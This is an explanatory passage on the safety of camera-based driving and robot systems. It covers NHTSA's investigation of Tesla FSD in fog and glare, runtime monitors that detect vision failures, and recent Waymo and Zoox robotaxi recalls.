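NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests to Tesla, several of them about the detector's training. NHTSA asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training and test data, how often the detector was right and wrong, and what threshold Tesla had set for an alarm. The answers could show whether the missed detections came from too few training examples or from a threshold that was too high. More training images would help with a shortage of examples but would not necessarily fix the threshold.

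A lower threshold would produce more false alarms. NHTSA therefore also asked what Tesla had changed to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real cases. The agency separately investigated unexpected braking in about 695,000 Teslas and closed that case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Making the detector much more sensitive could still be unsafe, since drivers may learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

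NHTSA also asked Tesla why, in 2024, it changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requested any tests of how the change affected drivers. A driver looking at the road could easily miss a silent yellow message, which would make even a prompt detection less useful.

The driver is legally in charge of a car using FSD. Tesla has repeatedly said that the system cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, according to the Daily Journal's 2024 article *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. But NHTSA thinks drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system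 has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video about its difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

Tesla's drivers must supervise an automated system, as Uber's operator in Tempe had to, but without the operator's training. Warnings in the manual do not make that supervision easier, although they matter in deciding who is legally responsible.

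### The case for cameras alone

Musk's main argument is that sensors can give conflicting readings. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he wrote in August 2025, in a post quoted by the news site Teslarati. He argued that such conflicts increase risk and that turning off the radar had made Teslas safer.

Conventional car radar measures distance and speed well but height and shape poorly, so it can fail to distinguish a stopped car from a metal sign above the road. A car that always relied on such a radar over its cameras would brake for signs, but the radar would add nothing if the cameras always overrode it.

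Musk's view was more qualified in private messages published by Electrek's editor, where he wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but said no such radar existed. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) disputes this and notes that high-resolution radar is now common. Some Tesla engineers had warned Musk against removing radar, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*.

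Tesla's other argument is the scale of its data. In a post that NHTSA quotes, the company said its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, so FSD can react safely to any situation, however rare. At about 200 million miles a day, the fleet certainly encounters a lot of fog. Tesla could use the recordings to train a network to recognise poor visibility and slow down, as careful human drivers do with only their eyes, but training cannot enable the network to find a vehicle that has left no trace in the image. The strongest case for Tesla's approach is therefore that a camera-only car can be safe in fog if it reliably detects the fog and drives slowly enough. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility.

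### The case for radar or lidar

Supporters of several sensors rely on the idea that different sensors fail for different reasons. The chance that a camera and a radar both miss a vehicle is

p(camera misses) × p(radar misses, given that the camera missed)

If the camera misses 1 vehicle in 100, the radar misses 1 in 20, and the misses are independent, then both sensors miss the same vehicle only 1 time in 2,000. The second sensor adds much less if the same conditions blind both.

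Low sun barely affects radar, which uses radio waves. Fog has little effect on it either, because the waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical droplet. Lidar emits its own light, which helps at night and against glare, but fog scatters that light in both directions. In the fog described above, with 100 metres of visibility, lidar would receive only about 5% of the light it would get back from an object 50 metres away in clear air. Lidar and cameras can therefore fail together in fog, so radar is the more useful addition to a camera there.

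Waymo's robotaxis use cameras, lidar and radar. Its head of onboard engineering, Srikanth Thirumalai, considers lidar and radar important to safety "under all conditions" (Mathews, 2025, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*). According to the investment research firm Contrary Research, Waymo showed examples in May 2025 of its vehicles using the full set of sensors to avoid pedestrians. A few examples chosen by the company show that the sensors can help, but not how often they do.

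In principle, software can answer Musk's question about which sensor wins by combining the readings. It multiplies the prior odds that a vehicle is there by one factor for each sensor, which measures how much more likely that sensor's reading is with a vehicle than without one. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and the radar's reading is 900 times as likely with a vehicle as without one. A camera image that shows only fog is equally likely either way, so its factor is 1. The odds become 0.9 to 1, a probability of about 47%, which is ample reason to slow down.

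If the software instead mistakes the fog for a clear view of an empty road, it might treat the image as 50 times less likely if there is a vehicle ahead than if there isn't. The estimated probability of a vehicle then falls below 2%, and the car drives on. Disagreement between sensors is therefore dangerous mainly when the software misjudges how reliable each one is at that moment. A car with radar still needs to detect when its cameras have degraded, but it then has another source of information about the road, whereas a camera-only car has to slow down or rely on its driver.

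More sensors are no guarantee, as the Tempe crash showed. A later section covers robotaxi recalls, including trouble with smoke.

### What measurements and crash figures can settle

Detection distances would test the two positions most directly. NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect an object and at which it can classify one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how accurately the system measures another vehicle's relative speed in each condition. The letter contains no such figures, and Tesla's answers may never become public. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the page for the preliminary evaluation were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

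NHTSA also wants the records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency says the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system in the nine crashes. Electrek thinks it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches hazards cameras miss, which is a reasonable guess from the title.

Public crash statistics don't show how well camera-only driver assistance works in glare, fog and dust. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), an article on the motoring site Paul Tan, gives figures from Tesla's safety report for North America, published in October 2026. The figures for Teslas cover 12 months.

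| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD engaged | 6,006,200 |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,221 |
| Average US driver, by Tesla's estimate | 660,164 |

Cars using FSD went about nine times as far between major collisions as the average driver, and about three times as far as manually driven Teslas. The second comparison is fairer because the cars are more alike. But it measures FSD together with a supervising driver, who may prevent many crashes or switch FSD off in bad weather.

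Nobody has independently audited the figures. Senator Markey's office argues in a letter that Tesla's records may leave out some of the most serious crashes, because the company reportedly received no data from several fatal ones. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's request uses 15 seconds. The difference could matter in fog, where FSD might hand control back to a driver who then has trouble avoiding a crash.

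An average over all driving would hardly reveal a problem confined to poor visibility. If 1% of FSD's miles were in glare, fog or dust, and crashes were ten times as common there, the overall crash rate would be only 9% higher than if those miles were as safe as the rest. The figures also do not compare camera-only Teslas with otherwise similar cars that use radar. The nine crashes are good evidence that the detector can fail, but they are little help in estimating how often, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles FSD has driven in poor visibility. They also do not show that radar would have prevented any particular crash.

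### The position in December 2026

NHTSA has not announced a recall or an end to EA26002. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the details of each crash. The answers on detection distances and the detector's training data were still due on 12 August. Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall* reports that on 4 December the agency rejected a petition about sudden acceleration, a separate case unrelated to FSD's cameras.

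Tesla began releasing version 15 of its FSD software to a first group of US customers on 21 November and plans a wide release in December. It claims "25x better handling of safety critical cases" but has not defined those cases or given the baseline. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla attributes the improvement to a new vision network trained on millions of internet videos. The notes also list better speed handling in bad weather, which could help in fog if it makes the car slow down sooner. Tesla has not published test results for glare, fog or dust.

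Version 15 also monitors drivers less strictly in the faster driving modes, although they must still watch the road at all times. If the degradation detector misses a fog bank, an attentive driver is the only remaining safeguard. Many older cars, which have Tesla's previous computer, still run a reduced form of version 14 instead of the new network, and the company has not said whether they will get version 15.

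## Detecting a vision failure while the robot is running

Tesla's degradation detector is a runtime monitor. An engineer building one has to find a signal that rises when vision fails, then decide how high it must rise before the robot reacts. Both choices are hard because the monitor has to work in the conditions the vision network was least prepared for.

### Signals a monitor can use

The easiest signal to obtain is the network's own confidence. A classifier gives a probability with each answer, and OpenVLA gives one with each symbol of a movement command. But as the fog example in the previous section showed, a network can be highly confident about an image that contains no useful information.

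Another option is an ensemble, which is several copies of the network trained with different random seeds. If the copies disagree about an image, at least one of them must be wrong, but they may also all make the same mistake. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one.

A monitor can instead measure how much an image differs from the training data. One common tool, an autoencoder, is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It gets good at rebuilding the kind of image it trained on. If it has only trained on images of dry runways, it will rebuild an image of a rainy one badly. The monitor uses the difference between the original and the rebuilt image to measure how unfamiliar the original is.

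Vision estimates can also be checked against the physical limits of the robot's motion. An aircraft cannot jump 3 metres sideways between two frames, so a position estimate that does so must be wrong. This check doesn't reveal a steady error, such as TaxiNet following a painted strip as if it were the centreline. Comparing the camera's estimate with another sensor's could reveal it, if the other sensor is working.

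Finally, engineers can collect examples of the robot failing and succeeding and train a second network to tell them apart. The network learns to detect failure directly, but it may miss kinds of failure that its examples didn't include.

### Unusual images and dangerous ones

An unusual image can be harmless; for example, a brightly painted aircraft parked beside the runway might cause an autoencoder to raise an alarm without affecting the steering. An ordinary view of the runway can still be dangerous if the aircraft being steered is near the edge and the network's estimate is slightly off.

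A large vision error does not always lead to failure. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) compared TaxiNet's errors at different starting positions with what then happened to the aircraft. The aircraft sometimes stayed on the runway after a badly wrong first estimate and sometimes left it after a nearly correct one. Changing the threshold for a dangerous error did not remove this mismatch. Even a monitor that measured the network's current error exactly would therefore give some false alarms and miss some failures.

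The distinction between unfamiliarity and failure matters even more for general-purpose robot arms. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection for vision-language-action models (VLAs), points out that these arms will often meet new tasks and may do them well. An alarm that treated everything unfamiliar as a failure would keep interrupting them.

### Setting the alarm level

An autoencoder's reconstruction error has no built-in threshold that marks danger. Conformal calibration sets one from recorded examples and limits the detector's error rate without assuming that the reconstruction error follows a particular distribution.

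Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, applied this method to a taxiing aircraft in the X-Plane simulator. They trained the aircraft's vision network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow, darkness and image problems such as motion blur. In one demonstration, rain began 20 seconds into each of 20 runs. The network's estimates immediately became much worse, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

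The researchers defined a fault as an estimate that was wrong by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. They recorded 100 calibration runs, using the true position from the simulator to stop a run at its first fault. From each run with a fault, they kept only one value, the autoencoder's error at that moment, because successive images are too similar to count as separate evidence.

Let |A| be the number of recorded faults and δ the share of faults the engineers are willing to miss. Leaving aside ties, the monitor raises an alarm when

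(number of recorded values above the current one + 1) ÷ (|A| + 1) ≤ 1 − δ

Suppose there are 99 recorded faults and δ is 0.05. The alarm then sounds when at most 94 recorded values are higher than the current one, meaning the current value is above at least five of them. If the next fault arises in the same way as the recorded ones, its value is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking. Only the five lowest places fail to trigger the alarm, so the monitor misses at most 5% of faults.

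The general bound is slightly looser because the numbers do not always divide evenly:

share of faults missed ≤ δ + 1/(|A| + 1) + shift

In this example the bound is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, plus the shift term. An alarm that comes after the fault has begun counts as a miss. The bound applies to runs that contain a fault, so if a third of all runs contained one, at most 2% of all runs would include a missed fault, before accounting for shift.

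The figure of 99 is only for easy arithmetic. About a third of the runs had bad weather, so the researchers probably recorded closer to 30 faults. With 19 or fewer faults, the method could keep the first two terms within 5% only by sounding the alarm all the time.

The bound holds even if the autoencoder's error has nothing to do with faults. In that case, the monitor would still catch about 95% of faults, but only because the alarm would be on about 95% of the time. A poor signal therefore leads to more false alarms without increasing the number of missed faults.

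### The monitor's own distribution shift

The shift term measures how much the faults met in use differ from the recorded ones. It is the total variation distance between the distributions in calibration and in use, which means the largest difference in any one event's probability between the two. Each distribution describes the aircraft's true state, its estimated state and the autoencoder's error at the first fault. The distance is 0 if the distributions match exactly and can be as high as 1.

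Suppose engineers calibrate the monitor in rain and snow, and the aircraft later taxis through blowing dust. If dust causes 20% of the faults in use and barely raises the autoencoder's error, the shift term could be as large as 0.2, raising the bound on missed faults from 6% to 26%.

The monitor is therefore also vulnerable to distribution shift. Engineers add it in case the vision network meets conditions missing from its training data, but the monitor's guarantee weakens when those conditions are also absent from its calibration data. Engineers can't measure this shift in advance, because they would need recordings of faults that haven't happened yet. Sinha and colleagues say that nobody can put a tight limit on the term for this shift without further assumptions.

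Calibration needs far less data than retraining the network. The researchers suggest making some trial runs before using a system in a new place, for example when taking an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe.

### Keeping a safe stop within reach

By the time the alarm sounds, the robot may no longer see well enough to find a safe place to stop. Sinha and colleagues therefore designed a controller that always has a plan for stopping. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again.

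At each step the controller makes a normal plan and an emergency plan. The emergency plan can use only measurements that do not depend on vision, which for the aircraft means its speed. It must end in a recovery set, a group of states where the robot can stay safe without vision. For the aircraft, that means standing still on the runway. The plan must also work from every position the aircraft could be in, given a vision error of up to 1.3 metres and 7 degrees.

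Both plans start with the same action. If the alarm sounds after the aircraft has taken that action, it can continue with the emergency plan, which the controller made while vision was still reliable. If there is no alarm, the controller makes a new pair of plans. Cruise's robotaxi, by contrast, based its decision to pull over on tracking that had already gone wrong.

The need for an emergency plan sometimes changes what the robot does in normal operation. In another simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road and could land safely on either side. The controller slowed the drone near the road until it found a route across that always kept a safe landing within reach. A simpler controller, which looked for a landing place only after vision had failed, brought the drone down on the road. The drone had a perfect alarm for vision failures, so these tests covered only the planning.

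The aircraft tests combined the controller with the calibrated monitor in 900 new runs. At every setting, the share of faults missed stayed within the bound. When the researchers allowed a total of 5% missed faults, the monitor almost never stopped an aircraft whose vision was working. When they allowed 10%, no aircraft left the runway. They also calculated that in over 80% of the runs with an emergency stop, the aircraft would otherwise have left the runway. The other stops were unnecessary, even if the vision error had passed the limit.

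The test runs had the same mix of weather as the calibration runs, so the shift term was zero. The results confirm that the method works under those conditions but don't show how well it would work in new weather. The controller also has no way to resume normal taxiing after an alarm, even if the rain stops.

### A monitor trained on known failures

Gupta and colleagues trained a monitor to predict whether the aircraft would leave the runway, rather than whether the vision estimate was wrong. They used the reachability analysis described in the section on TaxiNet to find every starting position that led off the runway. They did this for 12 combinations of runway, time of day and cloud, and generated 20,000 images for each. They then used the results to label all 240,000 images automatically as safe or dangerous.

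In tests at 5 pm, a time missing from the monitor's training data, it caught between 90% and 97% of dangerous images, depending on the runway and the cloud. The tests covered the three training runways and two new airports. The monitor had learned to flag views of the runway's edge and of markings that TaxiNet mistook for the centreline. It had also learned to treat one view as dangerous by day but safe at night, when the runway lights helped TaxiNet find its position.

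The researchers compared this monitor with an ensemble of five TaxiNets that differed only in their random starting values. In some positions from which the aircraft failed, the five networks confidently gave similar wrong estimates, so the ensemble raised no alarm. They probably shared these errors because they were trained on the same data. The ensemble also raised false alarms in some harmless positions, where the networks disagreed.

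The trained monitor had weaknesses too. It was poor at detecting the failures that occurred when yellow lines on one test runway confused TaxiNet, and none of the training runways had such lines. The monitor also made mistakes near the boundary between safe and dangerous positions, where two almost identical images can have different outcomes.

Chakraborty and colleagues later used conformal calibration to set the alarm level for an improved version, aiming to catch 99.5% of dangerous images. The table shows results from evening tests. Accuracy is the share of all images, safe and dangerous, that the monitor classified correctly.

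| Alarm level | Dangerous images caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard setting | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Calibrated on the training runways | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| Recalibrated with images from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% |

Calibration on the training runways fell short of the target on average because the test images came from a different time of day and partly from different runways. Reaching the target required calibrating on images from the test conditions and accepting more false alarms. The trade-off was particularly poor at San Francisco's airport in clear weather, where calibration on the training runways raised the share of dangerous images caught from 99.4% to 99.9% but lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 72.3%.

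The fallback slowed the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image. With the monitor running, the system processed 25 images a second, down from 33. At that rate, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop, even if every image were flagged. Still, the share of starting conditions from which the aircraft ran off one runway fell from 25.75% to 14.83%. The analysis looked only 10 seconds ahead, so some of the slower aircraft may not have reached the edge yet. The researchers also tried switching to a noisy GPS position after an alarm, which greatly reduced failures and let the aircraft keep taxiing.

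### Failure detectors for robot arms

A robot arm can fail in many ways, such as dropping an object, putting it down crooked or freezing halfway through a task. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a detector that learns only from successes, which avoids the need to collect examples of each kind of failure.

The most reliable of the several signals tested came from a network trained to turn familiar observations into random noise of a known size. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce larger outputs, so the detector uses the size of the output as its score. Normal scores change as the arm reaches, grasps and lifts, so the alarm level changes during the task too. The researchers calculated the average score at each moment over a set of successful runs, then set the alarm level far enough above that average that about 95% of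 successful runs would never cross the alarm level.

This calibration should limit false alarms to about 5% of successful runs, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on missed failures. Sinha and colleagues calibrated their monitor on faults, so their guarantee covers missed failures instead of false alarms.

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that finish without an alarm. An alarm that always sounds scores 50%. The best signal in each test scored about 74% on average, which could mean catching 74% of failures and wrongly flagging 26% of successes. Users would probably get somewhat worse results because they would have to choose the signal in advance.

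Like the aircraft monitors, the detector had trouble with new conditions. The researchers crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green towel when it had trained with white and grey ones. With alarm levels set under familiar conditions, most signals did worse in the new ones, and some flagged nearly every run. The robot's successes were often slow or jerky in these conditions, which made them look like failures. Setting the alarm level from successful runs in the new conditions helped, but that requires recording those runs first.

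FAIL-Detect is fast enough to use while the arm moves. In simulated tasks, its most reliable signal took 0.033 to 0.04 seconds per step. An alternative method that generates 256 possible movement plans and checks them for consistency took 1.45 seconds. On average, the fastest signals also triggered an alarm before a successful run would have finished.

*SAFE* describes a detector that reads a VLA's internal features, the numbers it computes just before producing a movement. A small network turns them into a failure score in less than a millisecond. Unlike FAIL-Detect, the detector must be trained on examples of failure. For the tests on a real arm, the researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, and left out three tasks each time they trained the detector.

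The table compares several signals on that arm. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Signal | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's confidence, best of four versions | 59.2% | 53.5% |
| Inconsistency between successive movement plans | 45.2% | 38.0% |
| FAIL-Detect's most reliable signal, adapted to VLAs | 64.4% | 52.2% |
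| Distance from past successes and failures | 80.4% | 60.3% |
| *SAFE* | 86.8% | 64.2% |

The policy's confidence detected failures little better than guessing. SAFE did best, but on new tasks it ranked the failed run above the successful one less than two-thirds of the time. In three of the five sets of experiments, most of them in simulation, it also gave more false alarms on new tasks than its calibration was supposed to allow.

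The amount of warning varied. In one simulated test, the detector predicted 40% of failures after the first step, before the arm had done much wrong, possibly because it recognised situations the policy usually handled badly. In the published examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. The comparison with human judgement also favours the detector, because the people marking the time of failure waited a few seconds before counting a stuck arm as a failure.

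*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tried to make these detectors cope with change by adding runs with extra objects, clutter and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data. On a real arm controlled by π0-FAST, a version of π0, its measure of how well the scores separated failures from successes rose from 0.55 to 0.67. With π0 itself, it rose from 0.26 to 0.38. *SAFECAST* calculated this measure differently, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table above.

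They also reported F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The last column gives the score of an alarm that sounds on every run.

| Policy on the real arm | SAFE | SAFECAST | Constant alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

The constant alarm scores well because the policies failed often in these tests. It would be useless in practice, but the comparison shows how much Rajaprakash and colleagues' detector still needed to improve when used with π0.

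Other recent work focuses on timing. For *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers checked recordings frame by frame to mark when the arm first clearly went wrong, and judged each alarm against that moment. *ReAP* (2026) aims to predict the risk of an action instead of recognising a failure that is already visible.

### What an arm can do after an alarm

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends partly on how often the arm fails. Suppose it fails 5% of the time, and its detector catches 74% of failures and wrongly flags 26% of successes. In 1,000 tasks, the detector would catch 37 of the 50 failures and raise 247 false alarms, so about six in seven alarms would be false. Raising the alarm threshold would prevent many false alarms but miss more failures. That might be acceptable for an arm folding towels, but not for one handling glass near people.

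*SAFE* lists stopping, backtracking and asking for help as possible responses but does not test them. Stopping is usually safe if the gripper is empty or holds something light. It is less safe if the arm is holding a pan over a flame, and opening the gripper could be worse. An arm can retrace its recent path using only the sensors in its joints, but something may have moved into that path, and the arm will still be carrying whatever is in the gripper.

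A recovery set could help here too. Before lifting a cup, for example, a controller could check that the arm could put it down again without the cameras, perhaps by lowering it until a force sensor detected the table. If not, the controller could choose another grasp or keep the cup over the table. After an alarm, the arm could then put the cup down safely and signal for help.

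## Robotaxi recalls and the limits of testing before release

A robotaxi has no driver to take over when its software makes a mistake, so its maker has to find dangerous behaviour before release or correct it soon afterwards. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and describe the remedy. Regulators call this a recall even if the cars only receive new software.

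Waymo filed three of the four recalls below, and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox filed the other. The last column separates failures of perception from bad decisions based on correct perception.

| Problem | Recall filed | Vehicles | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Decision |
| Waymo: flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Decision |
| Waymo: freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Both |
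| Zoox: heavy smoke | July 2026 | 105 | Perception |

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. In one case in Austin, Texas, a student was still in the road, according to a school district letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

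Waymo had programmed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the software could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the path. The rule had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, which began with a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions.

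The perception system had evidently recognised the bus, because the car yielded to it. The new prediction method then triggered an old rule at the wrong time. Retraining TaxiNet had a similar side effect, improving its performance on one stretch of runway but worsening it on others. Tests of each part alone could easily have missed the school-bus fault, since the new predictions may have been better on average and the rule worked as written. A test of the whole system would have found the fault only if it included a bus that stayed still in a way that misled the new predictor.

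Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. A safety committee approved an urgent update on 30 October, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

The fault described in the filing probably doesn't account for every incident. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, but Austin's school district alone had issued 20 by 1 December, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May, which suggests that at least one happened before the August release.

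### Driving into water the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and carried on at reduced speed. The flood swept it into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

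The software recognised the hazard well enough to justify stopping, so the main fault was in its decision to slow down instead. Waymo doesn't explain that decision. The software may have given too much weight to the risk of a collision from behind if it stopped on a fast road. Judging the water's depth is also much harder than detecting water, because a camera captures only the surface.

Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain (ODD). On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. A company can do this within hours because it doesn't need to retrain a network or change how the car drives. This restriction was an interim measure, and NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

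Such a restriction works only if the company can tell when conditions are outside the ODD. A month later, a storm flooded parts of Atlanta, and a Waymo car got stuck before the National Weather Service issued a flood alert and before Waymo's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

The journalist Rachael Knudsen was riding in another Waymo that day, and it got stuck three times. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that the car first tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. A remote worker had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it entered a flooded road at normal speed. This doesn't match the defect described in the filing, in which the car detects water and slows. The perception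 system may have missed the water. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

Waymo paused service in six southern cities during the May storms. In November it paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later it stopped rides across the Bay Area before the next storms arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Pausing service based on a forecast avoids the delay that caught the cars in Atlanta, but it also takes them off many roads that would have been passable.

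### Construction zones and smoke

The construction-zone recall involved both kinds of fault. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April in which cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

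Those causes need different repairs. Better recognition may require more training images of cones and signs, but a car that recognises the cones and still rates the closed lane as safer needs different priorities. Waymo changed both recognition and priorities. It also made cars slow down as soon as they detect a possible construction zone, obtained better information about planned roadworks, and allowed remote staff to do more if a car entered them.

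Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets.

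On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes, for which it was still working on a remedy. It filed a second recall that day after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The software may have dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, much as the car in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, but Waymo's public account doesn't establish this. The two recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

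Zoox had the clearest perception failure. On 20 June, one of its empty cars encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene with no cones around it. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it out in reverse. Zoox acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke.

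Zoox's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. Radar can detect a fire engine through smoke, but detecting the engine doesn't make the software treat the smoke itself as a reason to stay away. Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then released new software on 15 July. The company found no similar event in its records. A week before the recall announcement, the top US vehicle safety official complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

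### Did the school-bus repair work?

Waymo said in December 2025 that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. By then, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to fix the problem.

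An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

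The November update made the car stay put instead of clearing the way, but it could not prevent a remote worker from giving the wrong answer. Remote assistance is a sensible fallback when the software's confidence is low, but the car's error rate then includes the worker's mistakes. A stricter design might have kept the car still until its own cameras showed that the stop arms had folded away.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents under review had happened after the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

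These statements are compatible. The first repair may have left other causes in place, and later changes may have dealt with them. A rough calculation shows how much a quiet period can prove. Before the recall, Waymo's cars were committing about 1.5 violations a week in Austin during the school year. If violations occur independently at an average of λ a week, the chance of none in t weeks is

e^(−λt)

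If the repair did nothing, the chance of one clean week would be 22%, and of two clean weeks 5%. Two clean weeks would therefore be decent evidence that the repair had some effect. But a repair that prevented nine in ten violations would also produce two clean weeks 74% of the time, so two clean weeks would not show that the problem was completely fixed. Showing with the same confidence that the rate had fallen to a tenth would take 20 clean school weeks, more than half a school year.

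Excluding the summer holiday, there were roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and NHTSA's announcement. The lack of citations is good evidence of a large improvement if Waymo's cars met as many buses as before and the district recorded violations as reliably. A citation requires somebody to record the car and act on the recording, and the count would also fall if the cars drove less at school times. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving at those times, and in an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it had.

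### How many miles a test needs

The same formula applies to crashes. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a particular kind of event. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

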